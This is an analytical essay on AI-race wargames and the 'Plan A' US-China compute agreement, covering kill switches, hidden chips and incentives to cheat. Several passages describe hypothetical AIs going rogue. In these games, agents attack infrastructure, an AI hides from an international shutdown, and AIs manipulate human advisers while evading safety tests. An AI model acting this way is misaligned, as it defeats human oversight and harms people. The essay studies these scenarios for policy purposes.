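The American government seldom took full control of a company in these games. In most of them, Washington and Beijing competed through their companies, using subsidies, contracts and partnerships. In a large minority they competed more directly, which often required some form of nationalisation. Chinese teams found this easy, and the Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned their moves jointly, unprompted.

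American takeovers usually came late, as public-private partnerships. The company often kept the final say over deployment, while the government supplied military protection. Players very rarely used the Defense Production Act. This resembles Washington's relationship with OpenBrain and gives little support to critics who expect earlier state control in America.

But the facilitators had made full nationalisation harder for the American team by adding extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The Fable 5 order in June 2026 met no such obstacle before it took effect, so a president may be able to do more by milder means than the games suggest.

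Governments were also slow. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were trying to automate large parts of the workforce. American teams were often distracted by elections, which the facilitator decided with dice every two turns. A new president from the other party often dropped the previous strategy, and trust between countries suffered most when a Republican replaced a Democrat. Gruetzemacher told Axios that races were very sensitive to changes of power in Washington. *AI 2027* largely avoids this problem because all its most important decisions come before the 2028 election. Plan A has to survive at least two presidential elections after the one that brings its author to power.

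The game offers little evidence about other countries. In early, unstructured versions, its creators tried adding actors that had no advanced AI research and no authority over those who did. These actors had few options and seldom affected the result. This supports *AI 2027*'s portrayal of Europe as passive, but the standard game has no team that could try an embargo on chip-making machines.

### Bad losers

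The games differed most from *AI 2027* in how the losing side behaved. When players discovered that a rival was close to the final technology, they often tried to stop the rival. In a typical example, China and Tencent launch a cyberattack to halt Alphabet's project or, if they can, steal its results. The attackers could equally be the United States and one of its companies. Some conflicts involved troops or autonomous weapons, and a few involved nuclear weapons.

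The facilitators became much more worried about war over the years. They observed that a losing state is likely to feel justified in attacking unless a treaty guarantees its autonomy after the winner deploys its AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion through theory, and the players acted on it, though they may not have read any of that theory.

Nobody can turn "quite a few games" into a probability to compare with Delaney's estimates, though. The facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, the study relies mainly on the memories of three people who designed and ran the game and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

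Players launched cyberattacks much more often than military attacks, perhaps because they felt cyberattacks broke fewer norms. This fits China's behaviour for most of *AI 2027*. Secret cyber forces caused more instability than armies did, possibly because everyone could see an army growing.

China's seizure of Taiwan's chip factories was a more serious departure from the scenario. It set American companies back significantly, and it gave China more chips when China could get the factories running again. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

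The players who represented China took AI safety at least as seriously as the American government teams did, and when China won, someone had often done a great deal of safety work. In AI 2027, by contrast, DeepCent races as hard as OpenBrain. But most players came from Europe or the United States and were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, so they may have made China too cautious.

Deals were rare and fragile. When teams agreed to slow down or work together, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated anyway. Hurried agreements near the end often led to cyberattacks or fighting instead of a safe finish.

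### Officials choose between China and the AI

Players at RAND, an American research organisation, have a narrower task. They meet as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders and others. Rich Girven writes that the exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts of what a real committee would do.

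*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game that put players in a situation close to the one Aschenbrenner describes. They first learned of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and was asking the government for direct support.

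Players often wanted to help the American companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China: those who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while others were more afraid of the technology and would have given up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players thus acted out the race Aschenbrenner describes, but some also favored the kind of deal he considers fanciful.

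Predd and colleagues found that players' attitudes to escalation depended on how large and lasting an advantage they expected the first country with AGI to have. Players who expected a decisive advantage were more willing to bypass normal government procedures. This is roughly the disagreement between Aschenbrenner on one side and Katzke and Futerman on the other. The players could not test whether China would start such a programme or whether an American company would resist the government, because the organisers had decided in advance that China would and that the company would ask for help.

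In another exercise, the players' opponent was the AI itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials.

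At first the players knew only that someone had attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attacks on their own. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

In the first half, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop Beijing from moving on Taiwan. If an AI had escaped control, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could therefore have started mobilising against it before needing its help in the second week.

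Once they knew the agents were acting alone, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing to have been set up before any crisis. They also looked for ways to fight back, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and wanted to shut down machines that the agents might control. But they thought the government was poorly equipped for a targeted shutdown and would need the companies' help.

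This differs clearly from the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which the president turns down China's unprecedented concessions. But Smith and colleagues gave their players a scenario with deaths, a global emergency and a confirmed culprit, while OpenBrain's committee has circumstantial evidence about an AI that still seems useful. The exercise supports the view that Washington would turn to Beijing after an unmistakable disaster, but it doesn't show that officials would do so because of a memo.

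The exercise also does not show that Beijing would agree, since nobody played China. The organisers decided the attack, the spread of the agents and the agents' silence in advance, and they set the story only 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world much like the present. The committee could recommend a shutdown or a deal, but the exercise ended before anyone learned whether either would work.

The essay *could a single rogue ai destroy humanity* describes a game that did continue past that point. The players included well-known AI thinkers and senior figures from government. When the AI went conspicuously rogue, they agreed to shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers. But this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers elsewhere.

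The players lost, although the game stopped before the final defeat. They had carried out a joint international shutdown, which happens in neither ending of *AI 2027*, but they judged that it came too late. Most of them agreed at the end that the AI would probably find some way to rebuild its power.

### One wise government at a time

In two other AI Futures sessions, one government was much more competent and more worried about AI than it is likely to be. In the first, it was the US government, which led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, much as in Plan A, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", it was the Chinese government, which considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

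Someone who played in both sessions attributed the difference to leverage. If talks fail, America can still win the race, provided it accepts some risk that AI will take over. China expects to lose the race, so it should accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the bargaining is. Suppose that Washington is sure it would beat China, and that a joint pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover to 2%. If Washington puts the risk of racing at 10%, then racing gives it a 90% chance of getting everything. It should accept a pause only if it keeps more than

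$$\frac{0.90}{0.98} \approx 92\%$$

of the gains, which leaves at most 8% for China. If it puts the risk of racing at 50%, it should accept anything above about 51%. China's own fear of AI appears nowhere in this calculation. A frightened Beijing can lower its demands, but it can't make a confident Washington want a deal.

In the session, China could put all its effort into catching up on computing power and be ahead of America on safety, yet it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the danger. When it tried to find allies for its own proposal, even economic partners such as Brazil refused because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

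The first session is no evidence that a real president would propose a pause, because the organisers had decided in advance which government would be wise. It does suggest that China would accept one. In "Optimal China", the other players were supposed to behave as their real counterparts probably would, and the AI's goals were drawn at random and could be good, bad or mixed. The story began about nine months before superintelligence, so Beijing had very little time.

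"Optimal China" also departed from *AI 2027* in its use of force, with non-nuclear missiles destroying data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because its monthly chip production was larger relative to the remaining stock. If Taiwan normally adds 5% to the world's stock in a month, for example, and missiles destroy 60% of the stock, the same production adds 12.5% to what remains. A blockade of Taiwan in late 2027 does little harm to OpenBrain if it already has its chips, but it could do great harm after a strike on the data centres.

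No company broke away from its government to make a separate deal. But one American AI company had an internal power struggle, in which it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before it starts work. OpenBrain's leaders never fight among themselves like this.

The AIs won largely by persuasion. After a certain point, everyone with real power needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. The companies had tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

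The game partly tested Buterin's hope that ordinary people would have AIs of their own. The public had access to the most advanced models for part of the game, but this made little difference. The five largest groups of AIs had around 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres grew from 20% of the world's total to a little over half, much as OpenBrain's share of computing power could grow in *AI 2027*. The public's AIs might have mattered more if there had been a pause.

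Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. It might have done better by pressing for a deal early in the game, before the American lead made one seem unnecessary.

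## Would the signatories keep the agreement in AI 2040?

Players in the tabletop exercises seldom agreed to slow down, and those who did often cheated. *AI 2040* depends on an agreement between the United States and China that has to last about ten years. The AI Futures Project assumed that each side would cheat if it stood to gain, and tried to write terms that both would keep anyway.

### The terms

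In AI 2040, a series of alarming models like Mythos persuades the US government in the late 2020s that it has lost control of AI but can't slow down alone without giving China the lead. China signs the agreement because it shares many of these fears and expects to lose the race.

As Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, the two governments start with new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of the two. Inspectors from both sides make sure these firms supply only licensed customers. The governments then look for the chips already in use. Most sit in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project thinks this search would find 98.5% of the chips already in use. Both countries move what they find into licensed data centres, where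 the other side's inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises Kokotajlo's interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $20 million to $200 million for a $20 billion site.

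Companies must publish how they design and train their models, though their customers' conversations stay private. Each government still regulates its own companies, but both forbid an intelligence explosion. Most progress under their shared ceiling comes from adding chips. Regulators hold back better algorithms because a secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. These rules delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

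Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites slightly lower estimates of 3–15% from individual team members, along with the team's estimate that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

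### Kill switches and data centres in Mongolia

The agreement lets the world's stock of AI chips keep growing, which makes a breakdown more dangerous. Kokotajlo points out that if the two countries started racing again, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. Tom Davidson calls these extra chips "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*.

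Plan A therefore makes the new data centres easy to destroy. Each government might hold a kill switch for the data centres its rival has built since signing. Or each might build its own new data centres in a third country near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. China could then destroy the American chips without attacking American soil, and vice versa. If the agreement broke down, both countries would be left with roughly the data centres they had when they signed.

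The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks complained that the project had not credited MAIM, his proposal for deterrence by sabotage, and the team promised to add a footnote. Unlike under MAIM, signatories of Plan A agree in advance to leave their data centres exposed.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one way to build such a switch. Each AI chip would contain thousands of tiny security blocks that let it run only with a valid cryptographic licence. The blocks would generate a new random number for each licence, so the owner couldn't reuse an old licence. With so many blocks, disabling a few wouldn't bypass the switch. A rival that controlled the licences could stop a data centre by refusing to renew them.

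But the owner of a locked chip can spend years looking for a way around the lock. Destroying the chips is more permanent, and siting them abroad makes that possible with ordinary weapons. A LessWrong commenter objected that Mongolia has only about two gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly twice what he believed Anthropic had needed to train Mythos. The AI Futures Project replied that companies would build new power stations along with the data centres. The host country would then have a large foreign industry on its territory that another foreign power was entitled to destroy, and it would want a say in when that happened.

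### Refusing to sign

China might not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months but lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, robots and electricity. Its author doubts that a country this confident would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it may not expect.

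Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, America would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to want one at the same time. The leader has to fear AI while the follower is still pessimistic about its chances in the race, and a change in the gap between them that makes one keener on a deal tends to make the other less keen.

Another commenter objected that the scenario distinguishes the interests of the president, Congress and the heads of AI companies but treats China as a single actor. Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people much richer, but it might reduce the power of the Party leaders who have to sign it, both abroad and over their own citizens. Someone replied that these leaders would be in far more danger if America won, since they might lose power or even their lives. But the same person thought Beijing currently sees AI as just an important economic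 and military technology, in which case its leaders won't give up much to escape a danger they don't recognise.

America has more to lose by signing because it is ahead. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe in a race that America would otherwise win, and $k$ the value of a tie as a fraction of victory. With Kokotajlo's 15% risk under Plan A, America should sign if

$$0.85k > 1 - r.$$

If a tie is worth half as much as victory, the president should sign only if he puts the risk of racing above 57.5%. If a tie is worth 90% as much, perhaps because half of an enormous fortune is more than anyone can use, the threshold falls to 23.5%. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions, AIs are more likely than not to turn on us, so signing makes sense to him for most values of $k$. A president who put the risk at 10% would never sign on these numbers, though he would probably also think Plan A safer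 than Kokotajlo does.

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. The objection doesn't refute a policy recommendation, but the calculation shows how much a president would have to believe before he thought following it served his interests.

### Hiding chips

A government that signs can still hide some chips before the inspectors arrive. The AI Futures Project estimated how much AI compute China could hide without giving America unambiguous evidence, assuming a well-run effort that begins a year before the agreement and a competent American search. Its 80% confidence interval was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia AI chip. Alexander's figure of 1.5% is just above the top of that range.

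In the branch of *AI 2040* where China tries this, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those do AI research. A reader questioned why the project would take until about 2044 to build superintelligence when an open race would have built it about a year after the pause began. The team answered that the project had far too little compute. Its 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do the computing that 100 million chips do in one. The team's forecast of little more than a decade already assumes a lot of help from other sources, such as better algorithms.

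A secret project would have to stay hidden and move fast enough to win. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% in this scenario and concludes that China would not find a secret project worth trying. The team is less sure than this suggests, since its members had different intuitions about secret projects and want more research on them. The estimate also depends on when the agreement starts. In the scenario, the two countries sign about a year before AIs can fully automate coding. A secret project would have less research left to do if the agreement came later, deep into an intelligence explosion, and one member wrote that secret projects would then be much more worrying.

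The project might also find a much more efficient way to build AI. One reader assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of a million billion operations per second (one petaflop). If so, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million brains if someone discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the team's model replies that such sudden leaps have been rare, and that he would worry more if Plan A gave people more means of finding one. This is reasonable, but a secret project needs only one such leap in ten years, and its researchers can read everyone else's published work.

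### Can regulators hold back algorithms?

The team wants to address that danger by keeping algorithms from improving quickly. It hoped that compulsory publication would help, because a company that has to give away each discovery has less reason to pay for research. But researchers like to publish, so the rule might also make it easier for companies to hire them. A commenter who hosts a podcast says that Romeo, a member of the team, found this argument compelling and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators.

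A critic on LessWrong doubted that the signatories could keep the agreement. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics email the American regulator to warn that the company's model seems subtly smarter. The regulator has only 200 staff, some of whom joined because an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the technique makes AIs more inclined to scheme. The president then has to threaten other leaders over a technical score during a war and an environmental conference. The critic thought that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and that the countries most willing to bend the rules would benefit.

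This is more worrying than a hidden data centre. Nobody in the story breaks the agreement openly, and each government has a good reason to be lenient with its own companies. Yet faster algorithms help secret projects most, because algorithms are the part of AI progress that those projects can copy. If regulators fail in this way, the chance that a secret project succeeds could rise well above 10%, even if no more chips are hidden.

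Cheats might also use declared data centres. According to another commenter, the AI Futures Project concedes that researchers could hide forbidden work in traffic that looks innocent to the monitors. The team aims for 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute has been verified. Even if it succeeded, the unverified 0.1% of 200 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, or 40% of what the secret project has in the scenario.

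### When cheating would pay

On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader disputed the claim that a secret project wouldn't be worth trying. He argued that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from agreeing to Plan A and running a secret project, whether or not the project succeeded. He therefore considered this much more likely than the team did.

The reader is right that slowing America would be a gain for China. But China gets it by signing, whether or not it also cheats. Write $D$ for what the agreement is worth to China while it lasts, including the American slowdown. Let $W$ be the value of winning through a secret project and $B$ the value of what follows if America catches China and ends the agreement. If $p$ is the chance of winning and $q$ the chance of getting caught first, cheating pays when

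$$p(W - D) > q(D - B).$$

A project that stays hidden but never succeeds has no effect apart from its cost. The American slowdown makes $D$ larger, which shrinks the left side and increases the right. The more China gains from slowing America, the more it stands to lose by cheating, as long as detection would end the agreement. The reader's argument explains why China might sign in bad faith, but the slowdown gives China no extra reason to hide chips.

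For example, let winning be worth 1, the agreement 0.5 and a breakdown 0.1. Suppose China has a 10% chance of winning and a 50% chance of getting caught. Cheating then offers an expected gain of 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.2, so China should comply unless its chance of winning exceeds 40%. But if a breakdown is worth 0.45 to China, barely less than the agreement, the expected loss is only 0.025, and China should cheat even though its project will probably fail. The AI Futures Project's figure of 10% therefore doesn't settle whether China would comply unless getting caught would also leave China much worse off than the agreement.

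China might lose little by cheating. America might have strong suspicions but no proof, and hesitate to end an agreement that its own economy depends on. The estimate of how much China could hide includes chips that it could divert without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. Beijing might also expect the agreement to fail anyway. Alexander notes that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026 after Russia and America fell out over Ukraine, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden stock of chips is useful insurance against the 48% chance of collapse or serious trouble within ten years, even for a government that hopes never to use it. Each side will also want a stock if it suspects the other has one.

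A secret project could also be worthwhile without producing superintelligence. One LessWrong commenter argued that in models with two countries, each can always gain by building an AI somewhat more powerful than the agreed limit. If both are very afraid of AI, they will set a lower limit but still have reason to exceed it. Someone replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. That is true, but a plan designed for governments that don't trust each other can't rely on it.

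Kokotajlo has another reason to doubt the reader's argument. He thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. That makes the slowdown worth less to Beijing, which weakens the case for signing in bad faith. It also makes compliance less valuable, so China would lose slightly less if it were caught.

### Who would press the switch?

A signatory might also leave openly once it is ahead. Publication makes it hard for either country to build a large lead in AI, but one country's economy could still grow faster. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown more than nine times as much. Plan A tries to prevent this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor and capping it at one doubling a year.

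If a country tried to leave anyway, its rival could destroy its new data centres but would expect to lose its own in return. This threat is quite believable in the first years of the agreement, but becomes less so as people come to depend on the data centres. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a dividend tied to the supply of compute. The dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A president who destroyed China's data centres in 2036 would expect to lose America's, and with them most voters' incomes. He might accept that to stop a dash for superintelligence, but hardly because a Chinese laboratory had exceeded the ceiling by a few per cent.

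Small violations therefore need a smaller punishment, and Plan A doesn't provide one. This is the main objection in the LessWrong critique. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that learn on the job. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements usually give the parties a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization does, so that the outcome doesn't depend only on who is stronger. He doubts any procedure would satisfy both countries, because each would object to rules under which the other could outvote it.

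Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and might work on it further, and he invited critics to propose something better. He argued that even with no procedure, the world would be better off than it is now, because everyone could see what the companies were doing. That is a reason to prefer Plan A to the status quo, but a government would still need a reason to give its rival the power to wreck its economy.

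The critic also feared that someone would press the switch for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, destroying everyone's chips would leave China relatively stronger. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would press it. As with MAIM, governments would have no signal as clear as a missile launch and would have to rely on experts, who often disagree about whether a training method is dangerous. A switch that discourages a dash for superintelligence could therefore cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

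### Rules that neither side would enforce

Kill switches can protect only the terms a rival cares about. Plan A also promises users privacy, and companies would not store some of their conversations. According to the critic, no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run with a full guarantee of this privacy, while up to 100 billion could run with none. Governments would have equipment that could read almost everything. If Washington started spying on Americans, or Beijing on the Chinese, the other government would have no reason to shut down data centres in response.

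One commenter generalised the point, arguing that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is another that differs only in letting the people who carry it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always do better to choose the second plan. The two governments could therefore keep all their promises to each other while breaking the ones they made to everyone else.

Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, are much less dangerous than a single dictator. He thought the racing plans were worse than Plan A on surveillance. He added that Plan A would still work with far more private use of AI and without its ban on open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines. These changes would give users a protection that doesn't depend on either government's goodwill, though he accepted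 that they would probably also let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually.

### Why not destroy the chip factories?

A government determined enough to sign Plan A might go further. The critic who imagined the Indian company asked why the two countries wouldn't destroy most of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, and disperse the engineers. He trusted officials far more to control factories than to control ideas. If the agreement later failed, he thought rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to make a new agreement.

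A member of the team replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was secret projects. A country with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little under Plan A, since everyone else would have hundreds of millions, but it could win if the rest of the world had destroyed its chips. In terms of the formula, dismantling the industry makes it harder to restart the race but raises $p$ for anyone who has cheated.

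The critic didn't think anyone would try to cheat. He thought governments that had just blown up their own chip factories would clearly be serious about the agreement. He put the chance that spies would find a secret project at more than 70%, and he expected the other powers to bomb it if they did. AI chips also wear out, in about five years by his estimate, and cheaters would have nowhere to buy more. These arguments are good if the fear of AI lasts, but weaker if a later generation of leaders sees the destruction of the chip industry as a foolish panic.

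The signatures would also be harder to get. The critic admitted that the announcement would cause a huge stock market crash, and guessed that Plan A would cause one 30–50% as large. Alexander's case for Plan A is partly that AI creates enough wealth to satisfy everyone, and a country without chips would have none of that wealth to share.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lies between the two. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. MIRI's researchers admit that the treaty would give up the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and would hurt industry and financial markets. They recommend it because they think racing is even riskier.

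MIRI's treaty and Plan A differ most in enforcement. MIRI's treaty would let members act against a country building superintelligence, including by force, even if that country had never signed. Under Plan A, each signatory gives its rival the means to punish it in advance, so nobody needs to bomb a country that hasn't consented. That makes Plan A less likely to start a war. But under MIRI's treaty, the world's economy would never depend on ever more powerful AI, so members could act against a cheat without ruining themselves. A secret project would be racing against rivals that had stopped, which makes good intelligence-gathering even more important than it is under Plan A.

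### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the two countries took a small step toward the scenario. The American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In its statement, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may reflect the doubt about whether Chinese leaders see superintelligence as the issue.

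RAND's players had wanted such a channel before a crisis began. If an AI escaped, officials could use the channel to tell each other quickly that neither government was behind the attack. It does much less to prepare for Plan A, which begins with an inventory of chips and foreign inspectors in data centres.

Kokotajlo, however, doesn't expect the agreement to start with a grand treaty. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he compares it to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would talk constantly and settle details as they arose. The wartime alliance held even though the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project throughout, and a dialogue between Washington and Beijing could grow into a similar alliance. But the wartime allies could both see the German army, while the danger that is supposed to unite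 Washington and Beijing would be hard to see while the agreement was working.

Kokotajlo would now put domestic rules first and invite China to match them. The rules might slow both countries down before Beijing agreed to anything, and they would also reassure Beijing that Washington was serious. But four days after announcing the dialogue with China, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.
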